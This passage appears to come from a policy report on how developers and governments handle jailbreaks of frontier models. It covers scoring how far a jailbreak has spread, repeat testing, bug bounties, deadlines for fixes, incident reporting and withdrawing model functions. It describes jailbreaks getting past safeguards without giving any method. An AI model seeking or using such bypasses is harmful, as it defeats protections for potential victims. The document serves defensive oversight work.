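The jailbreak has not spread widely, so the developer has time to build and test a fix. During those few days, it could limit exploit development to verified users and let everyone else keep using the model for other tasks. A full shutdown would do little good, because the only people known to have the jailbreak are the ones who reported it.

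If someone then posts the jailbreak publicly, diffusion rises to the highest level even though the model hasn't changed. The developer should restrict the affected functions within hours, and shut the model down if it can't restrict them reliably. But if the best public alternative could also write 12 of the 20 exploits without a jailbreak, the unlocks score would be low, and even a published jailbreak would need only a routine fix.

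CNAS doesn't assign weights to the axes, so two officials could agree on every score and still disagree about the response. Diffusion is also hard to measure, because a criminal who has found the same jailbreak won't report it. Officials should treat a low diffusion score as provisional and revise it if monitoring shows similar requests from other accounts.

The capabilities a jailbreak unlocks are easier to measure, provided the testers use difficult targets. Under the CNAS proposal, the agencies would reproduce the jailbreak, try variants and run it against other companies' models. CNAS then lists increasingly strong responses: fixing the particular jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, requiring verified identity, and cutting off public access. The government can also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would be useful even if the jailbreak had already spread.

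### Repeat testing and bug bounties

A test of safeguards applies only to the version tested and the attacks known at the time. Developers changed the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 after outsiders had tested them. Senator Maria Cantwell's October plan calls for continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). At a minimum, testers should repeat their tests after any major change to the safeguards and whenever a substantially new method of attack appears.

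UK AISI's work on Sol is the best evidence for repeat testing, since each round found universal jailbreaks that the previous fixes hadn't prevented. It also shows that repeated tests don't guarantee progress. Testing doesn't directly affect ordinary users, but the fixes that follow may block more of their work. The more immediate problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic can stop giving UK AISI access to their models whenever they like.

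The evidence for bug bounties is weaker. Anthropic's private competition on Fable 5 found no jailbreak, but UK AISI found one within hours. A bounty that finds no jailbreak is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to release.

Bounties are cheap, hardly affect legitimate users, and give people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them privately. The jailbreaks 0DIN has collected, some of which worked on Fable 5 on its first day, help a developer only if the developer sees them.

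### Deadlines for fixes and incident reports

The software industry's usual 90-day deadline is long partly because users have to install the fix. A jailbreak fix for a hosted model reaches everyone as soon as the developer turns it on, so a deadline of days is realistic for a serious jailbreak. Anthropic needed no more than about three weeks to train, test and deploy its classifier for the Amazon technique.

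Shorter deadlines lead to cruder fixes, and even the classifier that Anthropic trained during the recall blocked more harmless work. A sensible rule would set one deadline for temporary restrictions and a later one for a tested fix, and require the developer to loosen the restrictions once the fix works. An independent team should also try variants of the jailbreak, since a developer under time pressure may block only the example it received.

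The evidence for incident reporting is mostly indirect. Outsiders still can't tell whether anyone has bypassed Sol's safeguards since July. A reporting law could provide that information, but only if it counts a serious jailbreak with no known victim as an incident. If companies had to report only actual harm, they could stay silent about a weakness that attackers had just started to use.

The reports should go to the government first, because publishing a working jailbreak would spread it. Reporting also reduces users' privacy somewhat, because a developer can report only the misuse it detects, and detection may depend on storing all users' traffic, as Anthropic does for Fable. Hospitals and law firms may have good reasons not to use a service that stores their traffic.

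### Withdrawing part of a model

A developer often has narrower options than a full shutdown like the one in June. Anthropic and OpenAI already run fallback models and trusted-access tiers, which they could use to withdraw one function and leave the rest of a model available.

A bill introduced in July would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Throttling a model, for example by limiting how many requests each account can make, would slow an attacker who needs many attempts but would do less against a universal jailbreak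 that works the first time.

Restricting accounts or tools is a more reliable way to withdraw a function than using a classifier to recognise cyber requests, because a jailbreak that fools the classifier will also get around the withdrawal. The developer could turn off long agentic tasks for everyone who hasn't verified their identity. That would also stop many ordinary programmers from doing their work, so it should last only until the fix is ready. Verified defenders lost their access in June, and they should keep it in any future withdrawal.

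Partial withdrawal and forced fixes don't work on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A rule for releasing such models should therefore depend on what the model can do with its safeguards removed, which testers have to measure before release.
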